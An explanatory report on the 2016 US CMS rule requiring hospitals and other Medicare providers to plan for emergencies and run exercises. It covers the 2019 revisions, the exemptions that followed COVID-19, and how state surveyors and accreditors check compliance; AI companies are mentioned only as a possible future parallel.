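# Mandatory emergency exercises for US hospitals under the 2016 CMS rule, and whether frontier AI companies could be made to exercise the same way

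## What is the CMS emergency preparedness rule, and why does it reach private hospitals?

The CMS emergency preparedness rule is a US federal regulation that requires hospitals, nursing homes and other health care providers to plan for disasters, train their staff and run regular emergency exercises. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the country's two large public health insurance programmes, published the rule on 16 September 2016 and began to enforce it on 15 November 2017. Medicare mainly insures people aged 65 and over, while Medicaid, which the states and the federal government fund jointly, insures people on low incomes. The rule reaches private hospitals because providers must meet it to be paid by either programme, whoever owns them. It therefore shows how a government can make private organisations rehearse for emergencies, as a regulator might one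 day want to do with frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

### Authority that comes with payment

No federal law requires all American hospitals to hold emergency exercises. CMS instead makes exercises a condition of payment. For Medicare's purposes, the Social Security Act defines a hospital as an institution that meets a list of requirements. The last item, section 1861(e)(9), covers any further requirement that the Secretary of Health and Human Services finds necessary for patients' health and safety. CMS (2013) cited that clause as its authority over hospitals when it proposed the rule. The requirements CMS issues under the clause are called conditions of participation, and hospitals must meet them to be eligible for Medicare payment. Medicaid regulations oblige hospitals to meet the same conditions. The Act has parallel clauses for other kinds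 of provider, though the wording differs slightly and the conditions sometimes have another name. Nursing homes, for example, must meet "requirements for participation".

Compliance is formally voluntary, because a hospital that took no money from Medicare or Medicaid could ignore the rule and would answer only to its state and local authorities. The rule therefore binds a provider about as much as the provider needs public money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Implementation Date Nears for HHS Emergency Preparedness (EP) Rule*, a 2017 briefing for Congress, most hospitals participate, many outpatient facilities do not, and assisted-living homes generally fall outside the rule altogether. CMS counted 4,928 hospitals in Medicare in September 2012.

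Most of the hospitals the rule covers are private. According to the American Hospital Association's *Fast Facts on U.S. Hospitals, 2026* (2026), the country had 5,121 community hospitals in the 2024 financial year. Of these, 2,984 were private non-profits, 1,224 were investor-owned and 913 belonged to state or local governments, so 82% were private. Community hospitals include all non-federal short-term general and special hospitals open to the public, as Becker's Hospital Review's *10 states with the most for-profit hospitals* explains. The remaining 979 of the country's 6,100 hospitals are mostly psychiatric or federal. The rule's requirements don't depend on who owns the hospital.

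### Katrina, Sandy and the case for a rule

CMS published its proposal on 27 December 2013 and opened it with a list of disasters: the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, the Gulf Coast hurricanes of 2005 (Katrina was the worst), the 2009 influenza pandemic, several years of floods and tornadoes, and Hurricane Sandy, which struck the north-east in October 2012. Sandy was mainly a recent reminder. The detailed evidence in the proposal's background chapter came from investigations of the earlier hurricanes, and the most damaging evidence concerned nursing homes rather than hospitals.

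The Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services had looked at how nursing homes fared. Nationally, 94% met the federal requirements for emergency plans in 2004 and 2005, and 80% met those for emergency training. Rates in the Gulf states were similar, but nursing homes there still had problems, whether they evacuated their residents or kept them in the building. Transport companies did not honour their contracts, food and water ran short, and the places meant to receive residents were unavailable or unprepared. Some administrators departed far from their plans because the plans were out of date or had no instructions for what was happening. The Inspector General recommended that CMS require specific content in nursing homes' plans, and reported in April 2012 that many of the same gaps remained.

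CMS concluded from these findings that the existing requirements were too weak. That is plausible, given how limited they were, but the findings could also be evidence that federal preparedness rules achieve little, since the homes that struggled had mostly complied. The Inspector General's figures don't show which interpretation is right.

The record for hospitals was more mixed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found after the 2005 storms that hospital and nursing home administrators evacuated only as a last resort, and that transport contracts were little help in a regional disaster because demand exceeded the community's supply of vehicles. But University of Pittsburgh Medical Center researchers, who assessed hospitals for the federal government in 2007, found that individual hospitals were significantly better prepared than when a federal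 grant programme began in 2002, and that exercises had become more frequent and better. They drew partly on conversations with 133 health officials and hospital professionals. CMS reported this work in the proposal, but still judged that the "regulatory patchwork" of federal, state and local rules and accreditors' standards fell far short of what was needed.

CMS received nearly 400 public comments, and most commenters supported a requirement to have an emergency plan. Opponents argued that CMS was imposing costs without paying for them, that hospitals were already prepared, that the proposal duplicated what accreditors demanded, and that requirements written for hospitals would fit other providers badly. CMS kept the structure but changed some details. CMS (2016) announced on 8 September 2016 that it had dropped a requirement for extra hours of generator testing, given facilities a choice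 of format for their second yearly exercise, and allowed a facility that belongs to a larger health system to join that system's common programme. The last change matters to many hospitals, since 70% of community hospitals now belong to a system. CMS also removed the word "ensure" from the regulation after commenters pointed out that some of what they would have to ensure might be beyond their control in a disaster. The final text, CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Emergency Preparedness Requirements* (2016), gave providers until 15 November 2017 to comply.

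### What accredited hospitals already had

Before the rule, CMS's conditions of participation required hospitals to have emergency power and lighting in certain areas and emergency supplies of gas and water. Private accreditors required more. The best known is the Joint Commission, which inspects hospitals against standards that CMS has accepted as equal to or stricter than its own. CMS may "deem" a hospital with such accreditation to meet the conditions of participation.

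Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission already had to analyse their hazards, keep an emergency operations plan, and work out how they would replenish food, water, fuel and medical supplies. CMS expected them to meet much of the new planning requirement with existing documents. Twelve days after the rule was published, the American Society for Health Care Engineering reached much the same view in a clause-by-clause comparison, *Implications of the CMS emergency preparedness rule* (2016), but identified some gaps. Most hazard analyses then in use left out arrangements with other institutions. Hospitals would also have to document their efforts to involve outside officials, and check that their plans covered every at-risk group and provided alternative energy for heating and cooling, fire alarms and sewage. Accreditors also had standards on exercises, and a crosswalk by Yale New Haven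 Health System matches the accreditors' training and exercise provisions in force in October 2016 with the CMS conditions.

The rule brought a much bigger change for other kinds of facilities. Community mental health centres and psychiatric residential treatment facilities, for example, had faced no federal emergency preparedness requirements. The rule's effect on hospitals is hard to isolate because many of them were already doing much of what it requires before CMS required it.

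### Four elements, eighteen kinds of provider

CMS built the rule around four elements, which it applies to every kind of provider with adjustments.

The risk assessment and emergency plan come first. The provider must take an "all-hazards" approach, which means building capacities that would help in many emergencies instead of writing a separate plan for each. The hazards include equipment and power failures, cyber-attacks, loss of part of the building, interrupted supplies, and whatever the local geography makes likely. CMS expects a hospital to identify the functions it has to keep going, the emergencies it can reasonably expect, and the help it might need from other institutions. The emergency plan must cover the hospital's particular patients, the services it could still offer, who takes over if its leaders are absent, and how it will work with emergency officials.

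Policies and procedures turn the plan into instructions for staff. They cover food, water and medicines, alternative sources of energy, tracking patients and on-duty staff, evacuation, and sheltering in place. CMS did not set the amount of food or water a hospital must have, reasoning that each facility can best judge this from its own risk assessment. A hospital also does not need a separate procedure for every hazard, since evacuation may work the same way in a flood as in a fire.

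The communication plan contains contact details for staff, patients' doctors and outside agencies, and a backup way to reach them. It also sets out how the hospital will share patients' information with any provider that has to take over their care.

For training and testing, the provider trains new and existing staff, repeats the training at intervals, and holds exercises to find weaknesses in the plan. The number and kind of exercises depend on the type of provider.

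CMS feared that very specific requirements would go out of date as technology and threats changed, and that very broad ones would be ineffective. The rule therefore prescribes the components of an emergency preparedness programme and leaves most of their content to the provider. It concerns continuity of operations during an emergency and does not require providers to plan for recovery afterwards.

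In 2016 the rule covered 17 types of provider and supplier, comprising more than 70,000 organisations. These included hospitals, nursing homes, dialysis facilities, hospices, home health agencies, outpatient surgery centres and the organisations that procure organs for transplant. CMS based the requirements for the other types on those for hospitals, relaxing them where they made little sense. An outpatient surgery centre, for instance, does not have to plan to feed people. The rule did not cover ambulance services or medical group practices, because CMS had no existing conditions for them that it could add to. CMS's *Health Care Provider Guidance*, last modified in March 2026, lists 18 types. The addition is the rural emergency hospital, a category of small rural hospital that CMS made subject to the same four elements in November 2022, according to ASPR TRACIE's *Rural Emergency Hospitals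 Requirements* (2023).

### Kinds of exercise and the HSEEP cycle

CMS relies on the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) for its exercise terminology. HSEEP, maintained by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), is the US government's standard method for designing, running and evaluating exercises. An exercise in this sense can involve discussion or action, as long as its purpose is to develop or check an organisation's plans, procedures and capabilities.

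In March 2012, tornadoes severely damaged Morgan County Appalachian Regional Healthcare, the local hospital in West Liberty, Kentucky, and mobile generators had to come in from other parts of the state. To see the differences, suppose a small hospital like this one wants to rehearse a tornado that cuts its power.

The cheapest way is a tabletop exercise. The chief nurse, the facilities manager, the administrator and a few others sit in a room while a facilitator describes the storm and the problems they face. The generator has failed, the road to the nearest large hospital is blocked, and two patients depend on ventilators. The group talks through what they would do, without moving any patients or starting any machines.

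In a functional exercise, the same people carry out their command and coordination work in real time. They open the command post, call the county's emergency managers, request a generator and decide which patients should leave first, while events on the wards and roads are still simulated.

A full-scale exercise puts people and equipment into the field, usually alongside other organisations. Ambulance crews arrive, staff carry volunteers down the stairs, and nurses treat mock patients. CMS's *State Operations Manual Appendix Z* (2021), the agency's guidance for its inspectors, sets no minimum number of participating organisations but recommends including at least local or state emergency officials.

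CMS also recognises mock disaster drills and workshops. A mock disaster drill checks a single function, such as switching to backup power. CMS defines a workshop as a planning meeting, seminar or practice session that sets the strategy and structure for an exercise programme, so it need not involve responding to any emergency.

Every HSEEP exercise, whatever its format, is part of a cycle. In the current doctrine, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), the cycle begins with programme management, in which senior leaders set priorities for a series of increasingly complex exercises. Each exercise then goes through design and development, conduct, evaluation and improvement planning. Planners choose the objectives before they write the scenario. Our small hospital might aim to move every ventilator patient onto battery power within five minutes. During the exercise,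 evaluators with stopwatches record what staff do.

Their findings go into an after-action report, a written analysis of what went well and what went badly. If staff took eleven minutes because the spare batteries were in a locked cupboard and the night supervisor had no key, the report would record the delay and its cause. An improvement plan then lists the corrections, each with an owner and a date. In this case, the facilities manager might have to move the batteries to an unlocked cupboard by the end of the month, and the chief nurse might have to add their location to the orientation for new staff. A later exercise can test whether staff have become faster.

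HSEEP remains in use. In June 2026, FEMA proposed to keep collecting after-action reports, improvement plans and two other exercise forms from state, local and tribal governments, some of which must submit them as a condition of federal grants (Federal Register, 2026). FEMA expects 471 submissions a year, which will take 14,458 hours to prepare, or about 31 hours each. The collection does not cover hospitals, whose obligation to analyse exercises comes from CMS.

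## What exercises must a hospital run, and what must it write afterwards?

CMS sets out a hospital's exercise duties in one paragraph, 42 CFR 482.15(d)(2). The current wording comes from CMS's *Regulatory Provisions To Promote Program Efficiency, Transparency, and Burden Reduction* (2019), which took effect on 29 November 2019. A hospital must test its emergency plan at least twice a year. One test is a full-scale exercise with the local community, or a functional exercise inside the hospital if no community exercise is accessible. The hospital chooses the format of the other test. After each test, it must analyse its response, keep a record, and revise the plan "as needed". The paragraph is only about 200 words long, so much depends on how CMS interprets it and how seriously each hospital takes it.

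### The community exercise and the exercise of choice

In its guidance, CMS calls the community exercise the "required" one and the other the "exercise of choice". The labels are slightly misleading, because a hospital must hold both and can choose only the format of the second.

The community exercise is the more demanding of the two because people and equipment go into the field and outside partners take part. CMS counts fire, police and ambulance services as partners, along with neighbouring providers that would help in an emergency. The hospital must "participate" but doesn't have to organise the exercise, so joining the county's annual disaster exercise would be enough.

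CMS did not define when a community exercise is not "accessible". In 2019, it wrote in response to public comments that it wanted providers to attempt a full-scale exercise within their community but understood that this "may not always be feasible". A hospital without an accessible community exercise must run its own functional exercise, which state emergency officials need not attend.

For the exercise of choice, the hospital can hold a second full-scale or functional exercise, a mock disaster drill, a tabletop exercise or a workshop. CMS left the list open with the words "may include, but is not limited to". But in later memoranda to inspectors, CMS treats those formats as the only options, so a hospital that used another format would be taking a risk.

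CMS prescribes the most detail for the cheapest formats. A tabletop exercise or workshop must have a facilitator, a group discussion of a narrated, "clinically-relevant" emergency, and problem statements, messages or prepared questions that challenge the plan. These requirements are hard to reconcile with the definition of a workshop that CMS borrowed from HSEEP, which is a meeting to plan an exercise programme. A hospital that wants its workshop to count should include an emergency scenario.

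A hospital with no community exercise available can meet the minimum by running a functional exercise from its own command post and holding a tabletop exercise in a meeting room, without moving any patients. CMS set no minimum length, number of staff or severity of scenario, and a hospital cannot fail an exercise. It can tell staff the date in advance. The main constraint on content is that the testing programme must be based on the hospital's own risk assessment and emergency plan. A hospital that ranked tornadoes as its worst hazard but rehearsed only small kitchen fires would have trouble defending its programme.

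### What CMS changed in 2019

The original 2016 wording was harder to follow. CMS (2018) required hospitals to hold exercises "at least annually" and then listed two required exercises. If no community exercise was accessible, the hospital had to run a full-scale exercise by itself. The regulation named only two options for the additional exercise, another full-scale exercise or a tabletop.

CMS proposed changes in September 2018 as part of a wider effort to cut regulatory costs under a January 2017 executive order. The package covered many subjects besides emergencies, including autopsies and portable X-rays, but most of the 620 public comments focused on emergency preparedness.

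Hospitals still had to hold two exercises a year. CMS added drills and workshops to the options for the exercise of the hospital's choice, and changed the fallback for the community exercise from a full-scale exercise to a functional one. CMS called the second change a clarification, but it also relaxed the requirement in practice, because a functional exercise does not put anyone in the field. One commenter complained that CMS was using "functional" and "full-scale" interchangeably. CMS rejected the complaint, but the 2016 wording suggests it had some merit, because it described a full-scale exercise inside a single facility.

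Outpatient providers got much more relief. Outpatient surgery centres, dialysis facilities, home health agencies, rural clinics and others went from two exercises a year to one, alternating between a full-scale or functional exercise one year and an exercise of their choice the next. CMS estimated that the change would affect 36,971 providers and save them $21 million a year. Organ procurement organisations need only hold a tabletop exercise or workshop each year.

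One commenter warned that putting providers on different schedules might discourage them from working together. CMS replied that it expected providers to keep making their best efforts. The worry seems reasonable, because a community exercise needs partners, and outpatient providers now have to look for such an exercise only half as often.

CMS also proposed that every provider review its emergency plan and retrain its staff every two years instead of every year. Advocates for nursing home residents overwhelmingly opposed the change to training, citing high staff turnover, changes of ownership and the poor performance of nursing homes in recent disasters. CMS found this persuasive and kept both duties annual for nursing homes, but moved hospitals and all other providers to a two-year cycle. A few providers of other kinds had also cited staff turnover, but CMS's response on training addressed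 only nursing homes. Unlike hospitals, nursing homes must also include unannounced staff drills in their testing.

| | Hospital, 2016 wording | Hospital, current wording | Nursing home, current wording | Outpatient provider, current wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises | Two a year | Two a year | Two a year, including unannounced staff drills | One a year for most |
| Community full-scale exercise | Every year | Every year | Every year | Every two years |
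| Fallback if none is accessible | Full-scale exercise in the facility | Functional exercise in the facility | Functional exercise in the facility | Functional exercise in the facility |
| Relief after a real emergency | Exempt for one year | Exempt from the next full-scale or functional exercise | Same as hospital | Same as hospital |
| Review of the plan | Every year | Every two years | Every year | Every two years |
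| Repeat training | Every year | Every two years | Every year | Every two years |

The 2019 rule also stopped requiring hospitals to document their efforts to contact emergency officials and their part in joint planning. Some commenters objected that state survey agencies would have no other way to verify the contact. CMS answered that providers must still have a process for cooperating with officials.

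### Hospitals in a larger system

A hospital that belongs to a health system can join the system's emergency programme instead of running its own. Paragraph (f) of the same regulation, which CMS did not change in 2019, allows this under conditions that stop the system from simply writing one plan and sending it to every site.

The system must be able to show that each separately certified facility took an active part in developing the programme, can use it and complies with it. The programme must allow for each facility's circumstances, patients and services. The system needs a risk assessment for the community and another for each facility. The shared training and testing programme must meet the same standard as a single hospital's.

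CMS did not specify in paragraph (f) whether one system-wide exercise counts for every hospital in the system. The conditions suggest that a hospital would at least have to take part for the exercise to count. If a ten-hospital system ran a full-scale exercise at its flagship site while the other nine hospitals carried on as normal, it would be hard to argue that the exercise had tested those nine hospitals' ability to use the plan.

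### The exemption after a real emergency

A hospital that activates its emergency plan because of an actual emergency can skip its next required full-scale or functional exercise, but it must still run the exercise of choice.

Under the 2016 wording, the exemption lasted for one year from the onset of the emergency. For a hospital with a fixed annual exercise, the old and new wording usually give the same result, because one due date falls within any twelve months. The change matters more for outpatient providers, whose full-scale exercise is due only every second year, because the one-year exemption could expire before their next exercise was due.

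The clause was hard to apply to COVID-19 because CMS had not explained what should happen if an emergency lasted for years. The President declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020, and many providers activated their emergency plans. That September, CMS's *Guidance related to the Emergency Preparedness Testing Exercise Requirements* (2020), a memorandum to state survey agencies, confirmed that these providers could skip their next full-scale exercise. They needed written evidence of the activation, such as staff alerts, patient transfer records, meeting minutes or incident command reports.

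As the pandemic continued, CMS revised the memorandum in June 2021 and May 2022. The final version, CMS's *Guidance related to Emergency Preparedness* (2020), was more lenient. If an inpatient provider was still operating under its activated plan, surveyors would treat it as having met the full-scale requirement for that twelve-month cycle. In one of CMS's examples, a facility skips its full-scale exercises in November 2020, November 2021 and November 2022, but holds its exercise of choice each January. If such a facility had last held a full-scale exercise in November 2019, it could have gone four years before the next one.

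CMS limited the exemptions. A facility that had returned to normal operations had to resume its exercises. Exemptions did not accumulate, so a hospital that faced both COVID-19 and a winter storm in the same cycle could still skip only one full-scale exercise. CMS also encouraged exempt facilities to hold exercises anyway.

That encouragement made sense. A real emergency tests a hospital harder than most exercises could, but it tests only the parts of the plan it involves. A hospital might have spent two years managing infection control and a shortage of beds without practising how to evacuate a ward or work without its computers.

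The COVID-19 memorandum expired on 1 May 2023. The public health emergency ended ten days later, as CMS's *Guidance for the Expiration of the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency (PHE)* (2025) records. The ordinary exemption is part of the regulation and remains available.

### A worked calendar

Suppose the small hospital from the tornado example joins the county's full-scale exercise every May and holds a tabletop every October. A nearby outpatient clinic holds one exercise each May, alternating between full-scale and tabletop. In March of the second year a storm cuts the power, and both activate their emergency plans.

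| | Hospital | Outpatient clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | May: full-scale exercise. October: tabletop | May: full-scale exercise |
| Year 2 | March: storm. May: full-scale exercise falls away. October: tabletop still due | March: storm. May: tabletop still due |
| Year 3 | May: full-scale exercise. October: tabletop | May: full-scale exercise falls away |
| Year 4 | May: full-scale exercise. October: tabletop | May: tabletop |
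| Year 5 | May: full-scale exercise. October: tabletop | May: full-scale exercise |

In year two the hospital skips its full-scale exercise in May but still runs its October tabletop, so its full-scale exercises end up two years apart. The clinic skips nothing in the year of the storm, because the exercise due that May is its exercise of choice. It skips the full-scale exercise in year three instead, fourteen months after the storm, so its full-scale exercises end up four years apart.

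The timing of the storm within the year makes little difference. If it had come in August of year two, after the May exercise, the hospital would have skipped the exercise in May of year three, and the gap between exercises would still have been two years.

Repeated emergencies make a bigger difference, because each new activation exempts the hospital from its next full-scale exercise, and CMS set no limit on how many years in a row this can happen. A Gulf Coast hospital that activated its plan every hurricane season could go indefinitely without a required full-scale exercise. It would get plenty of practice with hurricanes but might never rehearse a cyber-attack with its outside partners.

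### The written record

A hospital that qualifies for the exemption must still analyse its response to real emergencies, as well as exercises, and keep a record. The hospital in the example would have to do this for the March storm.

The hospital must analyse its response to "all drills, tabletop exercises, and emergency events", keep documentation of them, and revise its emergency plan as needed. CMS kept this wording unchanged from 2016. Read literally, it omits full-scale and functional exercises, but CMS presumably meant "drills" to include them, since it would make little sense to require a written analysis of a tabletop discussion but not of a full-scale exercise.

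The regulation does not mention an after-action report or an improvement plan. It sets no format or deadline for the analysis and does not require the hospital to send it to anyone. In the COVID-19 memoranda, CMS added that the documentation would include any revisions to the plan that resulted from the "after action review process". CMS recommends that inpatient providers keep at least two years of records and outpatient providers at least four, which matches the period surveyors review.

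The phrase "as needed" lets the hospital decide whether anything should change. CMS wrote in 2019 that facilities should update their programmes more often than every two years when, for example, they learn lessons from an exercise or a real event. But the regulation has no test for when a revision is needed.

The testing paragraph also requires a hospital to revise its plan as needed, but does not clearly require it to fix other problems that an exercise reveals. In the earlier example, staff took eleven minutes to move ventilator patients onto battery power because the spare batteries were in a locked cupboard. If the plan itself was sound, the hospital could record the delay, conclude that the plan needed no revision, and leave the batteries where they were. Other safety requirements might still require it to move them.

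If a hospital significantly changes its emergency policies and procedures, it must train staff on the new version. CMS added this requirement in 2019, when it made routine training less frequent. Staff who missed an exercise can learn its lessons through this training, but only if the hospital has decided to change its procedures.

### Is HSEEP binding?

Hospitals may use HSEEP, but the CMS rule does not require it. Neither the 2016 nor the 2019 wording of the hospital regulation mentions HSEEP, although CMS took its vocabulary from it.

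Several commenters on the 2018 proposal urged CMS to follow HSEEP more closely. One suggested requiring an "operations-based exercise", HSEEP's term for a category that includes drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises. CMS refused, because a drill would then have satisfied the main requirement. It wrote that it had "attempted to align" its terminology with HSEEP, and encouraged readers to consult the HSEEP guidelines for definitions. It linked to the April 2013 edition, and FEMA issued a new one in 2020.

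CMS titles Appendix Z "Interpretive Guidance", and guidance of that kind explains a regulation to surveyors without adding legal duties. CMS updated the appendix after the 2019 rule, revising the guidance on training and testing and clarifying the exemption for real emergencies.

A hospital can therefore comply with the rule while leaving out much of what makes an HSEEP exercise informative. CMS does not require hospitals to set objectives in advance, use trained evaluators, write an improvement plan that gives each action an owner and a date, or make their exercises more complex over time.

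The improvement plan is probably the most important omission. If nobody is assigned to make a correction by a set date, the same correction can easily appear again in the next year's analysis. Objectives also matter, because a hospital that never decided how quickly staff should move the ventilator patients has no standard for judging whether eleven minutes was too slow.

Providers can adopt these practices voluntarily, and ready-made forms make that easier. A nursing home association's template, *After Action Report/Improvement Plan*, includes an improvement planning matrix and lists HSEEP among its terms. A facility that completed it properly would do more than the regulation requires.

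### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

The exercise duties were still in force in early 2026. CMS published notices in June 2025 and February 2026 to renew its approval to collect the paperwork that the emergency preparedness rule generates. The filing, *Information Collection Request*, covers training and testing materials and is labeled "Not associated with rulemaking".

In November 2026 CMS proposed changes to its participation requirements for 21 types of provider and supplier, according to Cedar News' *CMS Proposes Rolling Back Hospital and Nursing Home Requirements* (2026). Gayed (2026) explains in *The Emergency Training Rule Costs Hospitals $173 Million a Year* that the proposal would repeal staff training mandates on patient transfers and the readiness of emergency services. Those mandates took effect on 1 July 2025 and are separate from the exercises that hospitals have had to hold since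 2017. It is unclear whether the proposal would also change the exercise requirement. Hospitals must still hold two exercises a year, because a proposal has no legal effect until CMS issues a final rule.

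## Who checks that the exercises took place, and what do they look at?

State inspectors check a nursing home's exercises about once a year. Most hospitals instead choose a private accreditor, which inspects them about every three years. An inspection, or "survey", will rarely fall on the day of an exercise, so the surveyor has to rely on what managers remember and wrote down. The main evidence on how well this works is *State Survey Agencies Need Additional Guidance to Assess Nursing Home Emergency Preparedness*, a March 2025 report by the Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services. The Inspector General found that CMS gives state surveyors instructions for collecting documents but few for judging them. A nursing home can therefore pass by having the right documents, even if its staff couldn't cope with a disaster.

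### State agencies and private accreditors

CMS leaves most inspections to the states. Under section 1864 of the Social Security Act, 52 state survey agencies (one for each state, Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia) inspect providers before they join Medicare, at intervals afterwards, and when someone complains. The state agency certifies whether the provider complies, and CMS decides whether the provider can stay in the programme.

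For most kinds of provider, an inspection by a CMS-approved accreditor can replace the routine state survey. CMS (2026) counted nine approved accreditors in June 2026. The Joint Commission was the largest in the 2019 fiscal year, according to PSQH's *2020 Report to Congress*. CMS renewed its approval for hospitals in June 2025 (PolicyRisk, *Joint Commission Gets CMS Nod to Keep Accrediting Hospitals Smoothly*, 2025).

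Nursing homes don't have this option. The Joint Commission accredits some of them, but CMS does not accept that accreditation for Medicare purposes, as it explains in *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026). A state agency therefore has to inspect every nursing home, which is one reason so much of the evidence on emergency inspections comes from them.

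CMS's *Fiscal Year 2026 Mission & Priorities Document (MPD)* gives the intervals for state surveys and ranks the states' inspection work in four tiers. For accredited hospitals, federal regulations require the accreditor to survey again within 36 months.

| Provider | Usual inspector | Interval between routine inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing home | State survey agency | At most 15.9 months, and at most 12.9 on average across the state |
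| Hospital without accreditation | State survey agency | At most five years, with lower-priority targets of four years at most and three on average |
| Accredited hospital | Accreditor | At most 36 months |

The odd decimals are there because CMS allows most of an extra month for surveyors to finish a survey already in progress.

These intervals matter because state surveyors check only the last two years of an inpatient provider's exercises. They will usually check a nursing home's exercises at two successive surveys. A hospital surveyed every three years could have one year of exercises that nobody checks, and a hospital that goes the full five years between surveys could have three years of them.

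State agencies still visit accredited hospitals to investigate complaints. PSQH reports that complaint surveys in hospitals rose from 1,294 in 2008 to 3,491 in 2019. CMS can order a full survey if a complaint investigation finds a serious failure. But complaints are unlikely to reveal a skipped tabletop exercise, since patients would not know about it.

### The people who do the checking

Surveyors normally check a nursing home's emergency preparedness alongside either the standard health survey or the Life Safety Code survey, which mainly concerns fire safety. A health survey team must include a registered nurse. Fire safety surveyors typically come through the state fire marshal's office or another agency that enforces the fire code. Nobody on either team needs a background in emergency management. CMS requires surveyors to take its 24-hour online course on emergency preparedness, and in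 2023 it added an annual test that uses hypothetical survey scenarios.

CMS also checks the state agencies' work. By law, it must itself survey a number of skilled nursing facilities equal to at least 5% of those the state surveyed that year, and never fewer than five. These surveys cover emergency preparedness as well as health and fire safety. CMS (2026) cut the basis for calculating the number by about 10% for the 2026 fiscal year, because a government shutdown in October and November 2025 had delayed federal surveyors' travel. LeadingAge, an association of elder-care providers, reports that monitoring of fire safety and emergency preparedness will also include desk audits.

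Some states use contract surveyors for nursing homes. HHS OIG's *CMS Could Improve Oversight of States’ Use of Contract Surveyors* warned that CMS was not monitoring this practice, which increased the risk that states had too few controls to ensure the surveyors met federal requirements.

### How reliable are the accreditors?

Accreditors typically charge the hospitals they inspect, and some have also sold them consulting. CMS describes such an accreditor as a private entity that profits from an "inherently governmental function". Concerns about accreditation are long-standing. The Government Accountability Office's *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004) reached the conclusion in its title after examining how well the Joint Commission's inspections identified hospitals that broke Medicare's requirements.

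CMS used to test accreditors by sending a state team to inspect some of the same facilities again. If the state team found a serious deficiency and the accreditor had reported nothing comparable, CMS counted the accreditor's whole survey as a miss. In fiscal year 2019, accreditors missed at least one serious deficiency in 42% of these repeat surveys at hospitals and 46% at critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural.

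These figures are worrying, but a survey counted toward the 42% if the accreditor missed even one serious deficiency, so it is not the share of all serious deficiencies that accreditors overlooked. Conditions in a hospital can also change between two visits. The rates do not show how often accreditors overlook a missing exercise, because they cover every Medicare condition, and the deficiencies state teams found most often were in the physical environment. The figures are also old, because CMS suspended the repeat surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic and had not resumed them by June 2026.

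CMS also piloted sending observers with accreditors on their hospital surveys. It did this for 30 surveys in fiscal year 2019 before pausing the pilot in August 2019. Under the rule it published on 16 June 2026, CMS will check accreditors by direct observation. This spares hospitals a second inspection, but surveyors may be more careful when they know they are being watched.

The same rule addresses practices that would weaken any check of exercise records. CMS had found that some accreditors gave facilities advance notice of surveys or let them choose periods when they would not be surveyed. Other facilities had kept their accreditation after CMS expelled them from Medicare. From 16 June 2027, accreditors must use the wording of Medicare's own conditions as their minimum standards, survey without notice, and put their surveyors through CMS's online training. CMS (2026) also barred them from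 running mock surveys for a client before its first accreditation survey or in the 12 months before a re-accreditation survey.

### From a missing record to the loss of Medicare payment

Suppose the small hospital from the tornado example is not accredited, and a state surveyor asks for its exercise records. The administrator has full records for both May community exercises and one October tabletop, but none for the other October. The surveyor cites the failure under code E-0039, and the state agency sends the hospital a statement of deficiencies on Form CMS-2567.

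The consequences depend on how serious the surveyor considers the failure. A hospital has a "standard-level" deficiency if it breaks part of a condition of participation without seriously affecting care. The deficiency is "condition-level" if it substantially limits the hospital's capacity to give adequate care or harms patients' health and safety. The most serious finding is "immediate jeopardy", which means the failure has caused, or is likely to cause, serious injury, harm, impairment or death.

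One missing tabletop exercise would probably be a standard-level deficiency. The hospital would write a plan of correction, perhaps promising to hold a tabletop next month and naming a manager to file the record. If the state agency accepted the plan and the hospital carried it out, the matter would normally end there.

If the hospital had held no exercises for years and staff did not know the emergency plan, the surveyor could find a condition-level deficiency. CMS could then set a date to end the hospital's Medicare agreement. The hospital could still correct the problem and ask for a revisit, and CMS would not end the agreement if the state agency found the hospital in compliance. Otherwise the hospital would lose its Medicare payments, and probably its Medicaid payments too if its Medicaid participation depended on Medicare approval.

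Nursing homes face an intermediate sanction. If a home remains out of compliance for three months, the law requires CMS to stop paying for new admissions. CMS can also stop these payments earlier.

CMS does terminate providers. Its June 2026 memorandum mentions facilities that lost their Medicare agreements but kept their accreditation, though it doesn't give the number of facilities or describe their failures. Termination over exercises alone is probably rare, because holding a tabletop exercise costs a hospital much less than losing Medicare. Terminating a hospital could also leave its patients without care, so CMS would find it hard to do over a missing exercise record.

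### What surveyors must ask about exercises

For its 2025 study, HHS OIG sent a questionnaire to all 52 state survey agencies, and all of them answered. It also questioned CMS staff and read the survey procedures for the 26 emergency preparedness requirements that apply to nursing homes.

Fourteen agencies reported problems with surveyors' expertise in emergency preparedness. Surveyors often had no such expertise when hired, and agencies struggled to replace those who had gained it. One agency wrote that it had neither the preparation nor the experience to judge a plan's quality. Staff shortages made this worse. HHS OIG cites a 2023 Senate committee report, which found that at least a fifth of nursing home inspection posts were vacant in 31 states and the District of Columbia, and at least half in nine states.

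Thirty-five agencies reported problems with Appendix Z, and many complained that it lacked detail. They said that surveyors applied it inconsistently, had no guidance on how to judge the quality of what they collected, and did not know what separated compliance from a deficiency. These counts may be too low because HHS OIG asked open-ended questions, and an agency could have had a problem without mentioning it.

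Appendix Z contains survey procedures, which surveyors must follow, and interpretive guidance, which they may consider. HHS OIG examined only the mandatory procedures. All 26 requirements had procedures for collecting information, but 25 had at least one procedure that did not direct surveyors to assess what they had collected. The count somewhat overstates the problem, because it includes requirements with only one incomplete procedure.

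For the exercise requirement, surveyors have four procedures:

1. Ask the facility's leaders to explain how managers and staff took part in scheduled exercises.
2. Ask for documents, which must demonstrate that the facility held the exercises the regulation describes.
3. If the facility did not join a full-scale community exercise, ask for a record of its efforts to find one, including the date, the people and agencies it contacted, and why it could not take part.
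4. Ask for the facility's analysis of its response and how it updated its emergency programme as a result.

Only the second procedure clearly calls for judgement, since the surveyor has to decide whether the documents show that the exercises took place. The third comes close, but the surveyor has to check only whether the facility gave its reasons, not whether they were good. The fourth does not require the surveyor to compare the analysis with the updates.

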